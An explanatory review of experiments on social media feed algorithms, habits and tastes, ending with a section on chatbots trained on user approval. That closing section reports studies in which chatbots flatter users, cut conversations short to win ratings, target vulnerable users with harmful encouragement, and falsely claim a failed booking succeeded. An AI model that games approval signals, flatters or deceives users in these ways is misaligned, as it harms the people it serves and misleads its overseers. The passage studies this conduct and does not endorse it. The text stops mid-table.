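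To explain why the effect might last, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension, which some participants installed, to record the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. On average, the algorithmic feed showed about 17 conservative posts and the chronological feed 15. Both showed more liberal posts, about 33 and 32, probably because the sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The largest political difference was in the sources. The algorithmic feed had 11 posts from news organisations, compared with 27 in the chronological feed, and 27 from political activists, compared with 22. The shift in opinion could therefore be due as much to the reduction in news as to the two extra conservative posts.

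The algorithm also showed people accounts they did not follow. The researchers could see which accounts some participants followed. Among those who started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of the people who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The increase was clearest for conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change whom people followed.

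A chronological feed shows posts from every account a person follows, so activists they followed because of the algorithm still appear after it is switched off. The researchers checked this by comparing people's chronological feeds, including those of people who no longer used them. After people had spent seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had kept using the chronological feed, a relative increase of 60%.

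However, new follows probably cannot explain most of the original shift in opinion. The share of people following any conservative account rose by only 3.7 percentage points. If those extra followers accounted for the whole average shift of 0.12 standard deviations, each would have had to move by more than three standard deviations (0.12 ÷ 0.037), an implausibly large change. People who already followed conservative accounts may have added more, but much of the shift probably came from what the algorithm showed people. That part would last only if people kept their new opinions after they stopped seeing the posts that prompted them, as someone who has come to see a criminal investigation as unfair may well do.

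Nature Asia's press release *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) says the effects persist after people return to a chronological feed. The experiment did not test this directly, because the researchers never switched the algorithm on for someone and then off again. They inferred this from a different group, who had been using the algorithm for an unknown time before the study.

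### People had chosen their starting feed

That inference holds only if the two groups respond to the algorithm in similar ways. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned who switched feeds, but people had chosen their own starting feed, and those on the chronological one had deliberately changed X's default setting. These 1,206 people may be unusual. The researchers suggest that people who want more control over what they see might both choose a chronological feed and react differently to the same content.

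If so, the algorithm might change the views of people who normally avoid it but have little effect on its regular users, even when they first started using it. Switching it off for those regular users would change little because there was little effect to reverse. The experiment's results fit both this explanation and the one in which the algorithm's influence lasts.

The researchers could rule out some differences between the groups as explanations for the asymmetry. People who started with the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%), and they used X more for serious news. When the researchers reweighted each group to match the other on such characteristics, the results hardly changed. They also used these characteristics to predict which feed each person would have chosen, and found that people's responses to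 a switch did not depend on their predicted choice. But they did not measure personality, and they acknowledge that unmeasured differences may contribute to the asymmetry.

The chronological group was also small, which makes the effect of switching on uncertain, and the true effect could be a third of the estimate. But this cannot explain why the experiment found no effect from switching off, because that result comes from the larger group. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 for switching off, so the experiment would almost certainly have detected a full reversal of 0.12. The two effects are also nearly three standard errors away from being equal and opposite. The asymmetry is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

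X could avoid self-selection by randomly assigning new users to the algorithmic or chronological feed when they join. If it later switched half of the algorithmic group to the chronological feed, researchers could see whether the switch reversed any change in political views among the same kind of people.

### Changing what the feed contains

Other researchers have changed particular kinds of content instead of switching a whole algorithm on or off. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that looked like YouTube and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments. In the first three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each following video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. Either two or three of the four recommendations took the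 same side as the last video, depending on the group a person was in, and the others took the opposite side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. They raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points, and lowered it by 12 points for conservatives. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), most of the effects on opinion were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, in which conservatives moved 0.03 toward the conservative end, and moderates who began with a conservative video moved 0.05 the same way.

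The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that a site leads people to ever more extreme videos. Liu and colleagues showed people a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed about the same. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on their opinions. Moderates' opinions did depend on whether the sequence was liberal or conservative, so the videos could persuade people.

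In contrast, an experiment by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed people's feelings about the other party within a week (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). In the summer of 2024, the researchers used a browser extension to reorder the algorithmic feeds of 1,256 X users. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

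Two experiments ran side by side, each with its own control group. One, with 727 people, tested moving hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced the number people saw by 91%. The other, with 529 people, tested adding hostile posts that agreed with the person's politics, which raised exposure to hostile posts by 23%. Participants in both then rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100.

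People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. Both estimates are imprecise, and the confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06. The final survey was the day after the experiment ended, so the study did not measure how long the changes lasted.

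In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach for longer, testing five new rankings on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. Some favoured posts that showed curiosity or compassion, or that people in both parties would probably value, and another added news from credible sources. Taken together, the five rankings reduced the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes more a day on X.

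### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change | People | Length | Effect on political views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, 2023 (Gauthier and colleagues) | Algorithm on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| X, 2023 (Gauthier and colleagues) | Algorithm off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 (Guess and colleagues) | Algorithm off | Over 20,000 on each | 3 months | None detected |
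| Imitation of YouTube, 2021–24 (Liu and colleagues) | More one-sided or more extreme videos | 8,883 | One session | Little or none |
| X, 2024 (Piccardi and colleagues) | Fewer or more hostile posts | 1,256 | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder towards the other party |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 (Stray and colleagues) | More constructive posts or news | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

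The asymmetry on X is consistent with the null result on Facebook and Instagram, because Guess and colleagues tested only switching the algorithms off. But they would also have found no effect if Meta's algorithms had never changed anyone's views. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to switch Meta's algorithms on for people who had not been using them.

X's algorithm showed people more political posts than the chronological feed did, whereas Meta's showed them fewer. Switching to the chronological feed therefore reduced the amount of politics people saw on X and increased it on Meta's platforms. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, by the organisers of the ranking challenge, argues that Meta's experiments probably found nothing because they tested the wrong changes, such as chronological feeds and fewer reshared posts.

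Piccardi and colleagues' results show that moving hostile posts down a feed can change people's feelings. This fits the explanation based on followed accounts, because a chronological feed still shows hostile posts from accounts a person follows, while the browser extension moved down hostile posts from any account. Experiments in which people deactivated their Facebook accounts, and so stopped seeing posts there from everyone they followed, also found some political effects.

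The asymmetry cannot explain the YouTube results, because Liu and colleagues added slanted recommendations instead of removing them. The sessions may have been too short to change opinions, or the experiments may have missed a small effect. The smallest change they could reliably detect was between 0.02 and 0.04 on the opinion scale, depending on the experiment. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 (an invented figure), an effect as large as the one on X would be 0.03, so some of the experiments could have missed it. They do rule out large and immediate changes of opinion. Real platforms also personalise recommendations using people's viewing histories, which Liu and colleagues did not do.

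Longer exposure does not always produce a larger effect. Stray and colleagues' new rankings ran for months but changed feelings by about as much as one week without hostile posts did. The comparison is rough, because the rankings differed and the researchers could not change what people saw on their phones, but it provides no evidence that small weekly changes add up.

The results also depend on which opinions an experiment measures. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in views on current events, such as the investigations into Trump, but not in party loyalty or feelings about the parties, which they suggest people hold more firmly. An experiment that measured only feelings about the parties could have missed the algorithm's effect on opinions about the news. Piccardi and colleagues did change feelings about the other party, probably because they removed nearly all of the most hostile posts,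 while X's two feeds differed much less in their political content.

### Engagement ranking or the owner's choices

The conservative shift on X could have come from ranking by engagement, if conservative posts attracted more responses in 2023. It could also have come from decisions by Elon Musk, who bought the company more than six months before the experiment and endorsed Trump a year after it. Gauthier and colleagues tested X's algorithm as a whole, so they cannot separate these two explanations.

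Musk cannot be the only reason the algorithm favours conservative posts. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-wing content under the previous owners. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the shift may be a by-product of ranking for attention. On this view, the same kind of algorithm could push people to the left in a country where left-wing posts attract more responses.

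*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) examined the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 Twitter users in February 2023, a few months before the experiment. The algorithm gave right-leaning accounts disproportionate exposure. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for whether an account posted agitating content, whether Musk had engaged with it, and what type of verification it had.

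The owner's choices may still have mattered despite these adjustments. An engagement ranking would probably favour agitating posts under any owner, but Musk decides which accounts to reply to, and the company decides what verification means and how much it counts. If right-leaning accounts are more likely to have a type of verification that the algorithm promotes, the company's rules will favour them even if no rule mentions politics.

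Researchers can remove the owner's influence by building the feeds themselves. William Brady and colleagues did this on Bluesky, which lets outsiders write feed algorithms. According to Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media*, they assigned 2,000 Republicans and Democrats to one of three feeds around the 2024 election. Compared with a chronological feed, the engagement-ranked feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* reports that people who used the engagement-ranked feed also overestimated how much Democrats and Republicans dislike each other.

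Engagement ranking can therefore increase outrage and distort people's beliefs about others even if a platform's owner doesn't intervene, but it would not necessarily have moved anyone's policy views to the right. The effects of ranking and of an owner's choices are also not entirely separate, because someone has to decide how much each kind of engagement counts. A researcher on a Stanford study of 715 American X users made this point in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. X's published weights are examples of such decisions.

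### Did any of these experiments observe a loop?

Piccardi and colleagues hypothesize a feedback loop that many critics fear, in which people engage with posts that match their politics, the algorithm shows them more of these posts, and they become more partisan and engage with such posts even more. None of these experiments observed the whole cycle.

Their own results provide little support for one of its steps. People who saw more hostile posts did not like or share a significantly larger proportion of posts. Hostile political posts also received no more engagement than moderate political ones, though political posts received more than other posts. An algorithm that ranked by engagement would therefore probably not have responded to this experiment by showing more hostile posts. A week may have been too short, and the sample too small, to detect a weak response.

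On Liu and colleagues' website, each choice determined which side most of the next recommendations would take, which created a simple loop. This loop weakens with every step if people choose at random. Suppose someone starts with a conservative video and three of the four recommendations always take the same side as the last video. The chance that the next video is conservative is 75%, but it falls to 62.5%, 56% and 53% over the following three choices, because every liberal choice makes most of the next recommendations liberal. The loop keeps someone on one side only if they strongly prefer that side. People chose videos that agreed with them only 4 to 5 percentage points more often than chance would predict. The website also used a fixed rule, whereas a real recommender would learn from people's choices.

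The experiment on X came closest to observing a feedback loop. The algorithm led people to follow new accounts, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds. The loop would be complete if the algorithm learned from those follows and showed these people even more conservative posts. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed opinions on current events only once, at the end, so they cannot tell whether the shift was still growing in the seventh week or had stopped after the first.

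The study's browser extension may have recorded some of the missing evidence. It saved posts from both the algorithmic and the chronological feed, whichever one the person was using. If the algorithm had learned from seven weeks of new follows and clicks, the algorithmic feed should have contained more conservative posts for people who had switched to it than for people who had stayed with the chronological feed. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and this comparison leaves out those who started with the algorithm, as most participants did, so it could detect only a large difference.

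## Do habits and tastes return when the recommendations stop?

Switching off X's algorithm for seven weeks did not change people's political opinions, but other effects of a feed may be easier to reverse. Suppose Ana has watched cooking videos at eleven every night for a year and wants to stop. The recommender may keep suggesting cooking videos for weeks. She may keep opening the app at eleven out of habit, whatever it shows her. If the videos have given her a love of cooking, she may keep that for life. Researchers have tested how long old recommendations persist several times and how long habits persist occasionally, but they have done little to measure lasting tastes.

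### How many videos YouTube needs to forget

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) measured how long YouTube keeps recommending far-right videos to someone who has stopped watching them. The researchers used bots, automated accounts that watched videos taken from the browsing records of real Americans. Each bot first watched 30 or 120 videos from the history of someone who watched a lot of far-right content, then switched to the history of someone who mostly watched moderate channels. At every step the researchers recorded the recommendations on the homepage and in the sidebar beside the video.

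The sidebar looked like a moderate viewer's within about 30 videos, whether the bot had started with 30 far-right videos or 120. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but it still showed a few far-right videos after 90. It changed more slowly when the bot had the longer history.

The sidebar result may have little to do with what YouTube had stored about the bots' earlier viewing, because a sidebar depends partly on the video next to it, and the bots were now watching moderate videos. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, avoided this problem by loading the same video each time they recorded the sidebar. They used automated accounts to test six ways of removing a topic from the recommendations, and none significantly changed the sidebar. The homepage is therefore the better test of what YouTube has stored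 about a person.

The figure of 30 videos is also hard to convert into days. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, so a recommender that gives less weight to older activity might respond differently to a real person. The bots changed their viewing completely and at once, whereas a person losing interest gradually would still watch some of the old content, giving the recommender further evidence of the old interest.

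More importantly, the system recommended the unwanted topic less only because the bots behaved differently. In the experiment by Liu, Wu and Resnick, some accounts only refreshed the homepage 40 times, and the topic did not become less common. If a year of videos has made Ana love cooking, she will keep clicking on cooking videos and the homepage will keep recommending them.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran another experiment to test whether recommendations or people's own choices keep them watching partisan videos. Four bots copied the first 60 videos in a real person's history. One bot then copied that person's next 60, while the others chose from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top one. The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the person's, and the gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content.

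The researchers conclude that people's preferences mostly determine what they watch on YouTube and that its recommendations, if anything, make their viewing more moderate. This finding applies to YouTube after its 2019 algorithm change, and it doesn't show where the preferences came from. Someone who acquired a taste for far-right videos from YouTube's recommendations in 2017 would produce the same result as someone who acquired it from a friend.

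### Telling a feed to stop

Ana could also tell the system that she no longer wants cooking videos. Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's controls for this in *Does This Button Work?*, a study for Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser. Their 22,722 volunteers used a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's recommendations. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons at random in the background. The researchers then checked whether YouTube kept recommending similar videos.

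The most effective button, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, while "Not interested" prevented only 11%. Tubefilter (2022) gives the underlying rates as 39% in the control group, 22% with "Don't recommend channel" and 35% with "Not interested". Research assistants judged only pairs of videos with a high risk of being similar, so these rates are not shares of everything YouTube recommended. Mozilla also published the timeline of one volunteer who removed a video about a medical emergency from their history. Similar videos appeared a week later and were still appearing after three months.

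Liu, Wu and Resnick got a very different result for the same "Not interested" button. Their 139 automated accounts each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as left-wing politics, and then repeated one action 40 times. Clicking "Not interested" removed an average of 88% of the topic's videos from the homepage.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found that TikTok's version of the button, "Not interested", was about as effective. They wrote software to copy one account's viewing history to several new accounts, so the copies differed only in what they did next. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested". The last figure was about the same as for accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking.

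| Action | YouTube, volunteers | YouTube, automated accounts | TikTok, automated accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% | 84% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% | Not tested |
| Deleting videos from the history | 29% | 77% | Not tested |
| Disliking a recommended video | 12% | 30% | Not tested |
| Skipping the videos | Not tested | Not tested | 48% |

The percentages are reductions in unwanted recommendations, but the researchers measured those reductions in different ways. An automated account that rejects one topic 40 times and has no other interests also gives the recommender a much clearer signal than a person who clicks now and then. Liu, Wu and Resnick point out that Mozilla's volunteers may have kept watching videos like those they had rejected. The automated accounts show what the buttons can do under ideal conditions, while the volunteers' results are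 probably closer to what most people experience. In a survey by Liu, Wu and Resnick, 44% of the Americans did not know that the "Not interested" button existed.

YouTube doesn't intend its buttons to remove whole subjects. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that filtering out entire topics or viewpoints could have negative effects, such as creating echo chambers.

### Does the old interest come back?

Kaplan and colleagues also had an account reject a topic for 200 videos and then start watching videos on it again, while a matching account continued to reject them. They counted a "relapse" if the first account then received significantly more videos on the topic than the second.

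| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

These relapses don't show that TikTok had retained the old interest. A new account that started watching cooking videos would also receive more of them than an account that rejected them. To tell whether TikTok had retained the interest or learned it again, the researchers would need to compare the relapsing account with one that was taking up cooking for the first time. If TikTok had retained the interest, cooking videos would return to the relapsing account faster than they reached the new one. The lower numbers in the last column suggest that TikTok did retain the record of rejection.

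All these figures may date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that rerunning earlier tests of TikTok's personalisation after three years gave significantly different results, and that small changes in the automated accounts' behaviour could also alter the outcome.

### What a reset can do

Instagram and TikTok let people reset their recommendations. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, explains that after a reset, Instagram personalises the feed again based on what the person does next. A reset changes the recommendations a person sees first, but not how they respond to them. If Ana resets her feed and still stops for every cooking video, it will fill with cooking again.

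Trattner, who studies news recommenders, distinguishes this fresh start from a correction. Someone who read about an illness for two weeks while a friend waited for test results may want only that subject removed. On October 13, 2026, Meta announced controls that let Facebook users make such requests in their own words, but Facebook combines these instructions with the signals it already uses. Trattner argues that a request to pause a topic for a month should last the full month, even if the person reads a related article during that time, and wants researchers to test whether topics return early.

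A platform could test how resets affect people by giving a randomly chosen group a reset that doesn't work. According to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026), New York's attorney general alleges that TikTok did this in 2023. The complaint alleges that the test involved thousands of users, including children, and that some of them pressed "Algo Refresh" and unknowingly kept their old recommendations. It also alleges that TikTok wanted to measure the effect on time spent and advertising revenue. It quotes an employee who objected that a placebo group defeated the purpose of a feature meant to give people control. TikTok says that the lawsuit misrepresents its practices and that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features.

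A placebo group would separate the effect of new recommendations from the effect of believing one has started afresh. If researchers told volunteers in advance that their reset might not work, they could get much the same information without deceiving anyone.

Instagram may offer another opportunity to study this. In December 2026, under a legal settlement, it began letting American teenagers opt out of its algorithm (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*). But teenagers who opt out will differ from those who don't, so simply comparing the two groups would not show the algorithm's effect.

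### How a habit of using an app persists

The best evidence on habits comes from an experiment on how much people use their phones. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, start from a model in which using an app today makes a person want to use it more tomorrow. The model represents the habit as a stock that grows with use and wears off without it:

habit next period = ρ × (habit now + use now)

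Here ρ is the share that survives from one period to the next. If ρ is 0, past use has no effect. The closer ρ is to 1, the longer a month of heavy use affects what the person does.

Habit is separate from self-control in this model. Someone may know that they will want to scroll tonight and be happy about it. Someone with a self-control problem scrolls more than they would have chosen in advance. Habit makes such lapses worse, because an extra half hour tonight also increases the temptation tomorrow. In a 2026 Brookings brief, the same researchers describe this as habit formation compounding self-control problems over time.

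They tested the model in 2020 on about 2,000 American adults, tracking their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They paid one randomly chosen group to use these apps less for three weeks. They gave another group a tool for limiting their own future use, but didn't pay them to use it.

While the payments lasted, the paid group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group. The difference was 19 minutes in the three weeks after the payments ended and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. Most of the reduction ended with the payments because it was a response to the money. In the model, the remainder comes from a weaker habit. It shrank by 37% between the two later periods, or roughly 14% a week. At that rate, it would average about 8 minutes over the next three weeks, though two measurements are a weak basis for a forecast.

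The people with the limit-setting tool cut their use by about 20 minutes a day. The researchers take this as evidence of self-control problems, because someone who was already using the apps as much as they wanted would have no reason to set a binding limit. Using the model, they estimate that people would use the apps 31% less without these problems.

People also seemed not to take their own habits into account. The paid group knew about the payments in advance, so anyone in it who realised that scrolling now would make it harder to stop later should have started cutting down before the payments began. The group hardly did.

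The 31% estimate depends on the model as well as the data. Some people may have set limits because researchers had just given them a tool to do so. The payments may also have had a lasting effect for reasons other than habit. In three weeks, people could have deleted an app, taken up running or found that they didn't miss Twitter, and none of these is the gradual wearing off that the equation describes.

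Experiments in which people leave a platform completely have found lasting effects too. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Several weeks after they were free to return, these users were using Facebook's mobile app over a fifth less than the control group and valued access to Facebook less. Their habit may have weakened, but they may also have learned that life without Facebook was better than they expected.

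In both experiments, people spent less time on everything in the apps, including messages from friends, and later returned to recommenders that worked as usual. The results therefore show that habits of use can last for weeks after their cause is gone, but they don't show how much of the habit came from recommendations. To measure that, researchers would have to change only the ranking and then restore it.

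### Why a short experiment can miss a habit

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new feed strengthens Ana's habit of opening the app. Each week with this feed adds 3 minutes to her daily use, and each week the existing habit loses a tenth of its strength:

habit next week = 0.9 × habit this week + 3

The habit settles at 30 minutes a day, where the weekly loss of a tenth equals the 3 minutes gained. If Ana then goes back to her old feed, the gain stops and the habit shrinks by a tenth each week.

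| Weeks since the change | Extra minutes a day after switching the feed on | Extra minutes a day after switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 8 | 17 | 13 |
| 13 | 22 | 8 |
| 26 | 28 | 2 |

A four-week experiment will measure a change of 10 minutes a day, a third of the eventual effect, whether it gives people the new feed or takes it away from long-term users. If daily use varies so much that the researchers can detect only differences of 15 minutes or more, both experiments will probably miss the effect, even though the feed accounts for half an hour of use a day. They would have to run for about seven weeks to detect it.

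A short follow-up can also make a temporary effect look permanent. Four weeks after losing the feed, people like Ana still have two thirds of the habit, and a researcher who stopped there might conclude that it would last. After six months the habit has nearly gone. Researchers need several measurements to distinguish a slow recovery from none. Luo and colleagues took several, and saw the bedtime campaign's effect on late-night use shrink over eight weeks.

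Slow change does not by itself make an effect harder to reverse than to produce. In the table, switching the feed on and switching it off always cause changes of the same size over the same period. Something else must therefore explain why switching X's algorithm on had different results from switching it off.

The example also assumes that every habit fades completely. A person might instead have two stable routines, one with the app and one without, and stay in whichever they are in until something pushes them out. Four weeks away from Facebook could then have a lasting effect on some people and none on others. The average might decline smoothly in either case, so researchers would need to track each person's use over time to tell which is happening.

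### Whether tastes return

A taste can outlast the recommendations and the habit. Ana could delete the app, go to sleep at eleven and still spend her weekends baking. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to offer people a neutral choice several times in the months after the recommendations stopped. None of the experiments on habit did this. They recorded minutes of use, which don't measure what people like.

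Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite research which found that the shutdown of Parler, a right-wing social media site, had little effect on how much conspiratorial content its users consumed overall. Users still wanted this content and found it elsewhere on the web, but many had probably joined Parler because they already wanted it. The shutdown also removed the posts and the other users along with any recommendations, so the finding doesn't isolate what happens when only the recommendations stop.

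The randomised experiment with podcast recommendations on Spotify had the opposite result. The differences between the groups shrank quickly once the experiment ended. If two weeks of personalised recommendations had given people new tastes, they would presumably have kept choosing similar podcasts. But two weeks may be too short for a taste to form, in which case there was little to reverse.

Even a lasting difference in what people choose may not be a change in taste. If Ana still watches one baker's videos a year after her feed stopped recommending them, she may simply have found out about the baker through the feed, or she may have subscribed to the channel and never got round to unsubscribing. Her choices among channels she has never seen, as in the experiment proposed earlier for Russell's claim, would be better evidence of her taste.

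## Do chatbots trained on user approval form the same loop?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a neural network that writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. After the model has learned from a huge body of text, engineers train it further with scores that rank some replies above others. Paid raters with written guidelines supply many of these scores. Companies also use signals from users, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two replies, or a return visit.

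Suppose Ana tells a chatbot that she wants to quit her job and open a bakery. She likes its encouraging reply and gives it a thumbs-up. Engineers use many such ratings to train the next model, which encourages people more. If Ana comes to expect encouragement and gives a thumbs-down to replies with less of it, her ratings help make the model after that even more encouraging. The loop requires that ratings change the model, that the model changes people, and that those people then rate replies differently.

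### Training on hearts

Meta has tested training on user ratings with its Meta AI chatbot, where people can put a heart on a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart. The engineers trained a reward model, a second network that predicts whether a reply will get a heart, and then used reinforcement learning to make the chatbot's replies score higher. Separate rewards covered helpfulness and safety. The engineers tested three versions of the chatbot on randomly assigned users.

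| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues trained the chatbot to earn hearts from users, a signal that correlated with people coming back. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. It also started saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished, because people often give a heart as they leave and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

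Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe a longer series of Meta models built to increase engagement. The models play characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team made 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, and after the public launch it trained new versions partly on people's conversations with earlier ones. Most of the reward came from annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. The engineers found signals from users too noisy for that role. They used two of them, a thumbs-up and whether the person carried on chatting within ten minutes, only to help select training examples.

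In week-long randomised tests, seven of the eight versions released after the launch raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in the amount of use per user. New feed algorithms usually raise engagement by around 1% or less, though a new product has more room to improve.

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored its replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on conversations from the public, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testers. When real people used it, usage fell by 2.9%. Training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored too highly, and the engineers now treat a rate above 65% as a warning.

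### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory, and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has not published a test that isolates the effect of the ratings.

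The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on users' choices in head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed people millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices did little better on internal tests of science or reasoning.

OpenAI's April update did well in the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a randomised test liked it. None of the tests a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The Decoder reports that this version won the user test because people returned more often. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, staff responsible for the model's behaviour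 had found it too eager to keep the conversation going.

User approval therefore affected both the training and the decision to release, and it would still have affected that decision if the thumbs ratings had been removed from training. Krueger and colleagues showed in experiments that keeping the best-scoring programs can favour behaviour that the training itself does not reward.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had seen the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company has since promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when user tests look good. The episode was too short to show whether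 people who received more flattery came to want more of it.

### Replies written for one person

A feed can only choose among items that somebody has already made, but a chatbot can also influence Ana by argument. It can write a case for her bakery that uses her savings, her town and her complaints about her boss, and it can answer her objections.

The shared model changes more slowly than a feed, which can respond to a person's likes within hours. Meta released about one new character model a month, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. One model also serves so many people that Ana's thumbs-up has almost no effect on the replies she gets.

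Stored memory can adapt a chatbot's replies much faster than retraining can. If the software saves facts from Ana's conversations and gives them to the model when she returns, the model has a profile of her, written in words instead of the numbers a feed uses. That profile can change the model's next reply to her. OpenAI says that memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company has no evidence of a general effect.

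Missing data, which hid Ana's interest in chess, is also less of a problem for chatbots. She can bring up chess whenever she likes, and when ChatGPT shows her two replies, the company learns what she thinks of an alternative. But the company still gets no feedback on a reply the model never writes, even if it's the one she would have valued most.

### Learning whom to flatter

A chatbot that can tell users apart may learn to flatter only those who reward flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and gave the ratings. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to make approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, then collected new conversations.

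The researchers set up four kinds of conversation in which a harmful reply could earn approval. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging users in therapy sessions to take drugs and act violently, agreeing with extreme political views, and leaving out the dangers when people asked whether to try something harmful. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot told users that the booking had gone through.

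In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of the users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give those users such encouragement and behaved normally with the other 98%. It identified them from background details that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though it also learned to target them when the details did not mention gullibility.

Suppose that, of 1,000 users, 980 approve of an honest reply with probability 0.8 and of a flattering one with probability 0.1. The other 20 approve of an honest reply with probability 0.2 and of a flattering one with probability 0.9. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart gets the most approval by flattering only those 20.

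| Strategy | Approvals from the 980 | Approvals from the 20 | Total |
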